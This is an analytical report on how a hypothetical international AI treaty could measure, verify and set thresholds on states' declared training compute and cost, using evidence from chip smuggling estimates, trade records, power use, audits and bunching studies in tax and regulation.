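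OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show how much totals can differ even when reported honestly. The company spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. A Chinese account of the same figures, 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), gives a net loss of about $39 billion, of which about $30 billion was a non-cash charge from revaluing investors' stakes. Without that and other non-cash items, the loss was $8 billion. Research and development cost about $19 billion, including researchers' pay as well as computing.

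Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have been more specific. They listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, from which Epoch AI extracted their spending on computing for research and development. Epoch AI relied on press reports for Anthropic's spending.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share of all expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | 45% |
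| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | 59% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | 42% |

MiniMax's nine months of research computing cost about 25 times as much as DeepSeek's V3 run. Although the companies differ, the ratio gives some idea of how much a cost figure for one final training run can leave out.

Compute estimates are very uncertain when companies disclose nothing. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses. For OpenAI, Epoch AI could start from the data centre power the company had disclosed, though it still had to convert that power into a number of chips.

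### Definitions, omissions and false statements

Suppose the developers in state A used 12 units of compute in a year and A reports 9. Perhaps the form asked only for pretraining, and the other 3 units went into reinforcement learning. Perhaps the form asked for everything, and a developer left out an abandoned 3-unit run. Or perhaps an official deleted a run from the records. Only the deletion is clearly a lie, but in each case the treaty body receives the same figure and A escapes its heavier duties.

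DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is an example of a difference in definition. The company stated which costs it left out, and the reported GPU hours are consistent with the model's size. Most of the confusion came from people who compared the figure with American companies' total budgets. China's EFLOPS figures are harder to classify. Using 16-bit numbers is reasonable, but Xinhua's report of the September total doesn't name the number format, and a reader who compared it with the 2024 total would see growth that didn't happen.

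Clearer forms would remove most differences of definition with little effort. To expose omissions, a form has to show where information is missing. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the company could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A treaty could let states withhold details on the same terms, so that the treaty body would at least know where the gaps were. A form with false statements will look complete, so catching them takes evidence from outside the state's own reports.

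### Accounting rules for cost and compute

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting what goes into a model. They wrote for national regulators, who compare one developer or model with a threshold, but most of the principles would work for a treaty too.

Casper and colleagues' main principle is to count all the computing and technical costs a developer incurs. That includes arithmetic the finished model didn't strictly need, such as multiplications by zero. It also includes versions the developer trained and discarded, and work outside the final run, such as preparing data or training a teacher model. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers move much of a project into categories that don't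 count.

The difference can decide whether a model counts at all. Take an invented project under the example's floor of 2 units:

| Work | Units | Final run only | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Discarded versions | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's own teacher model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Synthetic data | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Tests done only for safety | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
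| Another company's open model | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.8, not counted | 3.5, counted |

The count excludes safety work so that developers aren't penalized for doing it. A developer could label ordinary research as safety work, so it would have to justify each exclusion in a form that auditors can check.

Open models and datasets from other developers are also exempt, because anyone can get them and their history is often impossible to trace. A developer could exploit this by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the compute already used. Casper and colleagues would therefore still count anything the same developer had released recently, for example in the previous six months. They treat companies in formal partnership as one developer, so two partners couldn't avoid the rule by passing a model between them. Under a treaty, a government laboratory could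 still openly release a large base model, and private companies in the same country with no formal tie to it could finish the work. To prevent this, the treaty would need to extend the rule on recent releases to everything released from within the state, or count the released model's compute toward the state's total.

Another principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the rules. Synthetic data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive and takes almost none. A developer near one threshold could switch from one kind of data to the other to stay under it, but the second threshold makes this less useful. The cost figure also helps when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the developer has an invoice but may not know how many operations the answers took. However, the definition of development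 leaves out staff pay and hardware purchases, so a state whose developers rely on brilliant researchers and few chips would still look small on both measures.

The remaining principles are procedural: developers may estimate what they can't measure, but must file an itemised report explaining their estimates and exemptions. They should also expect regulators to update the standard often, perhaps every three or six months. Treaty members could hardly renegotiate that often, so they would have to delegate the updates to a technical committee.

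Dean and Larsen describe records that could supply the data for an itemised report. Each company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, listing the type of work, type of chip and hours for every job. Auditors could add up the entries under whatever definition the treaty adopted. Leaving out one large run would also be harder, because the hours have to match the chips the company has.

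These rules make honest reports comparable. A developer can still invent entries, but would have to make a specific false statement, which inspectors can investigate and courts can punish.

### Errors follow rewards

China's computing totals currently count toward national targets, and officials look bad if they miss them, so they have a reason to count every site and choose a number format that gives a higher total. If a treaty attached heavier duties to the same total, they would have a reason to report a lower one. A low figure can also bring prestige, and much of the fame of DeepSeek's V3 came from how little it seemed to cost.

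China's coal statistics have understated output when low figures were convenient. In the late 1990s the central government ordered many small mines to close. Official figures put coal output in 2000 at just under 1 billion tonnes, down from 1.4 billion in 1996. Many of the mines had kept working, and the local officials who were supposed to have closed them had little reason to report their output. Statisticians later raised the figure for 2000 by 30% or more.

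A larger correction came in 2015, when China's statistics bureau used an economic census to raise its figure for 2012 coal consumption from about 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes, or 17%. The New York Times reported that November that the extra coal meant more carbon dioxide each year than Germany emits from fossil fuels. Much of the missing coal had gone to small companies and factories that the regular surveys covered badly. The bureau found and published the error itself, so this looks more like weak data collection than national deception, although provinces and companies had their own reasons to misreport.

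An error of that size would matter near a threshold. If A understated its 12 units by the same proportion as China had understated its coal, it would report about 10.3, barely above the duty threshold of 10. Coal is easier to track than computing, because it arrives by rail or ship and leaves ash. But small computing sites are much like the small sites that the coal surveys missed.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows that the body compiling the figures can also come under pressure. The report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments wanted a high rank to attract investors, and some got it lawfully. The ranking covered only each country's largest city, or the two largest in the most populous countries, so a reform there counted as a reform of the whole country.

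In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in the data for four countries. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition and should have been 85th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have been 63rd instead of 62nd, and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th. The United Arab Emirates stayed 16th after correction. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior leaders while the Bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. The changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. The Bank released the investigation and discontinued the report on the same day.

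A treaty body would face the same pressure, except that states would want lower figures. Those with the most computing would probably also be its largest funders. A one-point change moved China seven places because many countries had similar scores, and a small change could likewise decide whether a state close to a threshold has treaty duties. The treaty could protect its statisticians by giving them a fixed budget and keeping them out of funding negotiations. It could also require them to publish the raw figures states submit and the conversion formula, so that any member could recalculate a rival's total.

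## Checking declared figures against independent evidence

To catch a false declaration, a treaty body needs an independent estimate of a state's activity, based on evidence the state did not supply. That evidence ranges from chip sales, which outsiders can study without permission, to records inside the chips. None of it is exact, and the size of the error determines which false declarations the treaty body can expose.

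### How accurate the estimate has to be

Suppose state A's developers use 12 units in a year, but A declares 9 and so stays below the duty threshold of 10. If the independent estimate is 12 give or take 4, the true figure could be from 8 to 16. A's declaration of 9 falls within that range, so the treaty body has no grounds to challenge it. If the estimate is 12 give or take 2, the range is 10 to 14, which excludes 9.

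The treaty body can challenge a declaration when

declared figure < estimate − error margin

If the estimate is right on average, a state can hide about as much as the error margin before it risks a challenge.

| Error margin, in units | Lowest figure A can safely declare | Units hidden | Does A escape heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | No |

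An estimate with a margin of error of 2 units would expose a declaration of 9 but not one of 10. Declaring 10 would let A avoid the heavier duties, which apply only above 10. To catch A, the margin must be smaller than the 2 units between its actual use and the threshold. A state that used 30 units would have to hide 20 to avoid those duties, so a much rougher estimate could catch it.

The table assumes that the estimate is exactly 12, but it will sometimes be too high or too low. If the margin of 2 is a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve, the treaty body would catch a declaration of 9 about four times in five. It would catch a state that hid exactly the margin half the time, and one that hid twice the margin 95% of the time. An honest state would also be flagged 5% of the time, which means an average of one false alarm a year among 20 honest members. The treaty body should therefore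 ask a state about a mismatch before imposing a penalty.

### Chip sales and trade records

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, so their sales give a world total that no government can change by misreporting its own share. This total is still an estimate because chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales, according to Epoch AI. Customs records show roughly where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

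These records don't show who rents a chip or what it is used for, and they leave out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats outside data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. A lower bound can expose underreporting only when a state declares less than that amount.

Traded goods pass through two customs offices, and comparing their records can reveal goods that somebody hid from one of them. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) measured the gap between Hong Kong's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products in 1998. They found that each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on a product was associated with about 3% more evasion.

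Much of the evasion was mislabelling, in which importers described highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this, they found no sign that importers under-reported total quantities. In furniture, for example, the average gap in 1996 was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items in a category than for the least taxed. After China made the taxes uniform in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%.

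The size of a gap was, on its own, a poor guide to evasion. On average, China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, apparently because Chinese customs officers counted some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong. Fisman and Wei could still detect evasion because there was no reason for these errors to grow with the tax rate. A treaty body could use the same method. If records of counted chips stopped matching when the treaty obligations began, while records of similar uncounted chips still matched, sloppy customs work would be an unlikely explanation.

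Epoch AI has applied the basic comparison to servers, the computers that hold AI chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the lower export figure, because smugglers have to fear American export controls and, since July 2025, Malaysian permit rules, whereas selling the chips inside China is legal. The gap could also have innocent causes, such as the two countries recording re-exported goods differently.

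A treaty would make customs records more believable, because the importing and exporting states would have opposite reasons to lie. The importer would want to record few chips, but the exporter would want to show that they had left, because they would no longer count towards its own stock. Comparing the two states' records would still miss chips made and used in the same country, which matters most for China, and chips declared as something else. In October 2026 Malaysia seized $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

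Traders also send goods by indirect routes. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, found that the higher the Chinese tariff on a product, the more of it went through Hong Kong instead of directly to China, although this route brought no legal tax advantage. Tracing individual shipments uncovers very little of this kind of trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian server records.

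### How many chips reached China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest estimate of the total through 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing. The estimate comes from two separate calculations.

One calculation starts with chips leaving legitimate suppliers. Epoch AI added up the public allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for possible false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The other calculation, which follows a method CNAS used for 2024, multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each one sells. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled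 chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips, and no court has decided either. One is the Megaspeed case, discussed below. In the other, American prosecutors accuse a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro or its other executives, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China.

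The published smuggling estimates share data and methods, so their apparent similarity is weaker evidence that they are accurate. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated about 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method. It also averaged its two calculations, which narrowed the range. Averaging reduces error when the mistakes are unrelated, but some of the same smuggling cases appear in both calculations, so the true uncertainty may be larger than stated.

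Even the stated range would be far too wide for a duty threshold. Scaled to A's 12 units, it would run from about 5 to 29, so A could declare 6 without contradicting it.

### Satellite images, power use and other physical traces

Economists have already used satellites to check official statistics. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared the GDP growth that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with changes in their brightness at night. For the same increase in light, authoritarian countries reported more GDP growth than democracies did. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true 4% would be reported as 5.4%. The discrepancy was larger when governments had more to gain from high figures, for example after a country became too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid.

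This is good evidence that autocracies as a group exaggerate, but it can't show that one country's figure for one year is false. Electrification, new street lamps and the mix of industries all affect how much light an economy produces, and only a large sample averages these out. Very few states train large models, so a treaty body wouldn't have such a sample.

The closest counterpart to night light for AI is electricity use and the heat it produces. H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed need about 70 million chip-hours to perform one unit, or 10^26 operations. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, that takes about 105 gigawatt-hours, or 12 megawatts running all year. A's three hidden units would need about 36 megawatts. That is hard to hide from the power company, and a site of that size has cooling equipment and electrical connections that show up in satellite images.

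Converting the power back into operations is much harder. If A's data centres use 144 megawatts and the chips reach 40% of their rated speed, the estimate is 12 units. At 30% it is 9, and at 50% it is 15. Not knowing the chips' actual speed therefore creates an error margin of 3 units either way, even if the treaty body knows exactly which chips are inside and how much power they draw. If half the chips serve customers, the training total at 40% falls from 12 to 6.

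Power use also can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no published study measures how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Small training runs barely show up in power data. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, averaged only 150 kilowatts during training, or about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day.

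The best-known success in catching undeclared activity involved CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and governments reported production close to zero. But stations around the world also measure how much of the gas is in the atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the amount had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

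Global measurements couldn't identify the country responsible. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used frequent readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, with weather models to trace where the air had come from. They attributed an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers that admitted using the gas. China stepped up enforcement, and global emissions fell sharply in 2018 and 2019.

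The estimate of 7,000 had an error margin of 3,000, which is proportionally wider than the margin on the estimate that failed to expose A. It was still precise enough because the declared figure was close to zero, so almost the whole amount was hidden. Rough physical evidence could similarly expose a state that claimed to have no large training runs but had a 100-megawatt data centre full of AI chips. It would be much less useful against a state that reported three-quarters of its activity.

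Training leaves nothing in the air that a station in another country could measure. Chip production is the closest equivalent in AI to the atmospheric total, because every chip comes from a factory. If the world's factories made 10 million chips and states declared a total of 9 million, the treaty body would know that a million were missing or broken, but not where to look for them.

### Cloud records and company accounts

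Cloud companies' rental records reflect actual use much more closely, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this check as ready to use today. But the records cover only rented chips, and the law may not require anyone to share them. Malaysia, for example, doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

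Software that recognises training from power and network patterns with the 95% accuracy already mentioned would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of them training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 47 or 48 of the training runs and 47 or 48 of the other jobs.

AI companies' own records could provide information that the cloud companies can't see. Under Dean and Larsen's November 2026 plan, each company would use its database of jobs to work out what share of its computing makes models more capable and what share stands idle. It would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. For research jobs, the auditor could look up the code and datasets. The published report would include any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate.

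It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as adding nothing to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is

1 − (1 − m)^30

where m is the mislabelled share of that category's computing. If a company mislabels 10% of it, the chance is 96%, but at 2% it is only 45%. A reader would also have to recognise the project as mislabelled from its description, and Dean and Larsen concede that the line between the two kinds of research is hard to define.

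They don't consider this basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies under a real limit would have strong reasons to evade it. They worry most that companies would run computations outside the logged systems or label capabilities work as something else. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. In their post about the plan, they say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail.

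If 6% held for a whole country, the margin on A's 12 units would be about 0.7, easily small enough to protect the threshold. But nobody has tried the method on a company that was cheating, so the 6% is more a design target than a measured accuracy. It also applies only to companies that let auditors in. A government laboratory or a developer that never registered would add nothing to the audited total, however good the audits were. Auditors would check how a company divides its computing, but a treaty body also needs to know how much computing there is.

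### Whistleblowers and inspections

A witness to the activity can tell the treaty body where to look, which no estimate of a national total can do. Singapore's 2025 investigation into suspected fraud in shipments of AI servers began with an anonymous tip, according to Fortune (2025). An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and international inspectors visited it the following year.

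Tips have no error range, and a rival could invent them. A lack of tips also doesn't show that a state has nothing to hide. A treaty can encourage tips by protecting and paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Large training runs need many engineers, some of whom will have worked abroad or want to. But protection does little for people who can't leave the country they would be reporting, so this check would probably work better in states that let people leave, which need it less.

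Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and compare both with the owner's list. These checks may not be conclusive, as the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, shows. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping to move restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and sent agents to inspect the company the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the government publicly confirmed in November 2026, as The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reported. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

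The suspicion rests partly on a gap between the number of chips imported and the number located. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Nvidia said that month that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses but did not say how many chips were there. According to further Bloomberg findings relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited reported having no Megaspeed hardware. The findings also include Malaysian records of at least 17,544 more Nvidia chips arriving in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed.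 Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements.

None of this proves that the chips went to China. Malaysia's prime minister told reporters there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, but his trade ministry was still checking customs records and stressed that it hadn't cleared the company (Teoh). Under Epoch AI's own model, it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

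Epoch AI estimates that the chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. If they are in use and run at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they could perform about 14 units of training in a year, more than A's entire total. The United States can demand records from the seller, which is more power than a treaty body would have, but more than two years after the inquiry began, the public still doesn't know where the chips are.

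A treaty could avoid some of these difficulties. Its inspectors could choose the sites themselves instead of relying on the seller's visits, and check all of an owner's sites on the same day so that nobody could move chips between them. Inspection would still cover only the sites that somebody had declared or found. It could also miss a large run that a developer had finished months earlier, because it would show only where the chips are now.

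### Records from the chips themselves

Inspectors would need a record of the chips' activity that the owner couldn't alter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging and the chip's own software can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the counters as suitable for countries whose companies cooperate.

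The paper describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of computing. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would be physically exposed. The other puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. This design would be easier to protect, but a single successful attack would defeat it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.

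A working meter could have a very small error range, but it would count operations without recording their purpose, so a treaty would need other evidence to separate training from serving customers. The larger problem is how long meters would take to deploy. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough metered chips were in use. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a state could train on older chips that had no meter.

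### Charging states that don't disclose

Combining several weak checks can reduce the error. Averaging four estimates, each with a margin of 4 units, would give a margin of 2 if their errors were unrelated. Estimates from power use and chip imports are partly related, because both depend on the same guess about how heavily the chips are used, so the improvement would be smaller. Cloud records and audits would help more, since they replace that guess with data. But a state has to allow them, and it has a reason to refuse, because under the rule for detecting underreporting, a wider error margin lets it hide more.

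A conservative default reverses this incentive. The treaty would charge a state that doesn't disclose at the top of the estimated range:

charge without disclosure = estimate + error margin

If A declares no figure and the independent estimate is 12 give or take 4, A is assigned 16. It can lower this to 12 by opening its records, and it gains more from doing so if it has obscured more. The EU's border charge on carbon is similar. Importers who can't document a product's actual emissions have to use a default value with a mark-up, which gives those with emissions below the default a reason to document them.

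A state that declares an implausibly low figure should be treated the same way as one that files nothing, or states would file false forms instead of none. Suppose A declares 9 and the estimate is 12 give or take 2. If the treaty body raised A's figure only to 10, the bottom of the range, A would still escape its heavier duties. The treaty body should instead let A choose between inspection and being assigned 14, the top of the range. If the estimate was wrong, an honest state could clear itself, though it would have to show inspectors some of its secrets.

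The default figure assigned to states that don't disclose must be high enough that they gain nothing by staying silent. A default of 16 units, for example, would reward a state that used 20 for not disclosing. Only states below the default would choose to disclose, so the treaty body should treat silence as evidence of a high figure and raise the default for states that remain silent.

Too high a default also causes problems. If outsiders know so little about state C that they estimate its 3 units at 3, give or take 8, its default would be 11. C would then take on heavier duties because it had few statisticians rather than because it trained dangerous models. The treaty could fund data collection in such states and apply the default only after a state had refused that help. It could also cap the default at what the chips known to be in the country could have done, which would protect a state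 with few chips. Neither measure would help a state that kept its records closed to protect military sites. That state would have to choose between secrecy and a lower figure, or let a small group of inspectors confirm a total without publishing the details.

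## Setting thresholds and scales for duties

Once the treaty body has a figure for each state, it needs a rule for turning that figure into duties. In the three-state example, a state takes on all the heavier duties once it passes 10 units. If state A's figure falls from 12 to 9, A no longer has any of those duties, whether its developers cancelled a run, moved it abroad or left it out of their reports.

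A gradual scale reduces what A gains from the same fall. Suppose the heavier duties cost A 120 a year (an invented number). A fall from 12 to 9 would save A all 120 under the threshold, but only 30 on a proportional scale that charges 10 per unit. A manoeuvre that costs 50 would therefore save A money under the threshold but lose it money on the scale. Drafters could also charge only for the units above 10, just as a higher income tax rate applies only to income above its threshold.

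| Fall in a state's figure | Saving with a threshold at 10 | Saving on a proportional scale | Saving if only units above 10 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 9 (state A) | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 to 27 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 to 0 (state C) | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The proportional scale spreads the incentive to hide units across all states instead of removing it. Even a state at 30 saves 40 by hiding 4 units, so errors also matter at every point on the scale.

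A treaty can scale the number of inspections or a state's contribution to the budget, but some duties either apply or don't, such as a rule that developers need approval before a large training run. Most treaties would therefore need at least one threshold.

### Bunching below a threshold

Economists use the term bunching for a pile-up of people or firms just below a threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied it in French tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly those of about 200,000 manufacturers. A French firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In one count, 416 manufacturers had exactly 49 employees and only 160 had 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

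Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of this distribution that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost France 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Those estimates assume that the firms really stayed small.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that many firms only claimed to have fewer than 50 employees. Employers fill in the headcount on their own tax returns, and a wrong number carries no tax penalty. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, where errors can bring heavy fines, the spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, which is hard to explain as carelessness.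 Under-reporting also seemed to help firms avoid having a works council, since the share of firms with one rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49.

The two teams disagree even about the payroll data, in which Garicano and colleagues still see a jump at 50, though a less clear one. Garicano's team also found that firms with just under 50 employees were unusually productive, which fits the idea that good firms were holding back their growth. But a firm that employs 55 people and declares 49 would look productive too, because the six hidden workers add to its output. Under-reporting probably explains much of the spike. Whether firms limit their size or only under-report it matters for a treaty, because only real cuts lower the risk.

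Mazhar Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* includes a study, with Henrik Kleven, of about 4 million Pakistani income tax returns from 2006 to 2009. Moving into a higher tax bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income, not only on the part above the threshold. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees, so someone earning 505,000 would have kept more money by earning 500,000. Taxpayers bunched below every threshold. Bunching was much more common among the self-employed than among wage earners, whose employers report most of their income to the tax authority.

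About 90% of the wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed whose incomes fell in these self-defeating ranges stayed there, perhaps because they hadn't noticed or couldn't easily adjust. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without such obstacles, bunching would have been 10 times as large among wage earners and 2 to 5 times as large among the self-employed. A government with lawyers and statisticians is much less likely to overlook a treaty threshold, so these studies may understate how strongly states would react.

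### How states behave near a threshold

A treaty with 20 members would have too few states for bunching at a threshold to be visible. The best evidence on states comes from larger panels. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018) examined the EU's ceiling on government deficits, 3% of GDP, using data on members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. It compared countries under the rule with countries outside it, giving more weight to outside countries that resembled those under the rule. The rule produced 20% excess mass around the ceiling. More than four-fifths of that excess came from countries that would otherwise have had larger deficits, and budget balances improved by 1.5% of GDP on average.

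This is encouraging, because much of the change seems to have been real. However, Caselli and Wingender count everything from a deficit of about 4.5% to a surplus of 3.5% as "around the ceiling", a range too wide to reveal much about states that aim to land just below a limit. Their data also come from official accounts, which Greece, for one, had to revise drastically.

A national AI risk metric would give states a reason to report low figures, as the World Bank's income limit for its cheapest loans and grants does for poor countries. Aid falls by about 59% as a share of national income after a country crosses the limit, according to Galiani, Knack and Xu. *Does it pay to be poor?* (Kerner, Jerven and Beatty, 2017) found that first-published income figures near the limit fit a pattern of under-reporting, but only among countries that depended on aid. The result is somewhat sensitive to dropping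 single countries. It also disappears in the revised data, which suggests that the treaty body could guard against under-reporting at little expense by recalculating duties whenever a state revises its figures and adding any duties the state had escaped.

States, unlike French employers or Pakistani taxpayers, can also bargain over the rule. In November 2003, France and Germany were both above the 3% ceiling, and they won enough votes among EU finance ministers to halt the procedure against them. The EU loosened the rules in 2005. In the three-state example, A's easiest move may be to refuse to sign until the threshold is set at 13. Bunching studies would miss this because A would never have to change its figure.

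### Ways to make the threshold harder to game

Averaging a metric over time makes a brief dip less useful for avoiding stricter duties. Regulators score the world's largest banks on 13 indicators of their importance to the financial system, and a bank whose score rises into a higher band needs extra capital worth 0.5–1% of its risk-weighted assets (Naylor, 2024). Banks report only year-end values, so they can shrink in December and grow back in January. Large EU banks cut their scores at year-end, and several have lowered their capital requirements this way.

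The Basel Committee, which sets the rules, called window dressing by G-SIBs "unacceptable" and proposed using annual averages, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. The financial industry bodies GFMA, IIF and ISDA, whose members would have to hold more capital if the proposal passed, replied that it doesn't rest on robust evidence.

A treaty that counted chips on December 31 would invite the same trick. A count of operations over a whole year is safer, but developers can still shift runs from one year to the next. With a three-year average, A's figures of 12, 12 and 9 come to 11, so A keeps its heavier duties. But averaging also delays duties for states that grow quickly. A state that goes from 3 units to 20 in the third year averages only 8.7, so it has no heavier duties in the year it becomes most dangerous.

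The treaty can avoid that delay by imposing heavier duties quickly and lifting them slowly. A state would take on these duties after one year above 10 and shed them only when its three-year average fell to 10 or below. French law did the reverse until 2019. A firm had to exceed the limit for 12 months within three years and then had another year to comply, a delay of at least two years, which is a long time in AI. But slow exit also delays the reward for real cuts, and it gives a state at 9.5 a stronger reason to keep its reported figure from ever exceeding 10.

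A state that wants to avoid duties has to lower every measure if exceeding the limit on any one of them triggers the duties. But if the duties apply only when a state exceeds every limit, it can lower whichever measure is easiest. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, has this weakness. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Requiring both spares small companies, as intended, but it also lets a developer avoid these duties by staying under either limit.

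Using more measures also produces more false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly puts an honest state over its threshold 5% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, about one in seven honest states will exceed at least one threshold. Extra measures also offer little protection against gaming when the same trick lowers many of them, as happens at year-end with the bank score's 13 indicators.

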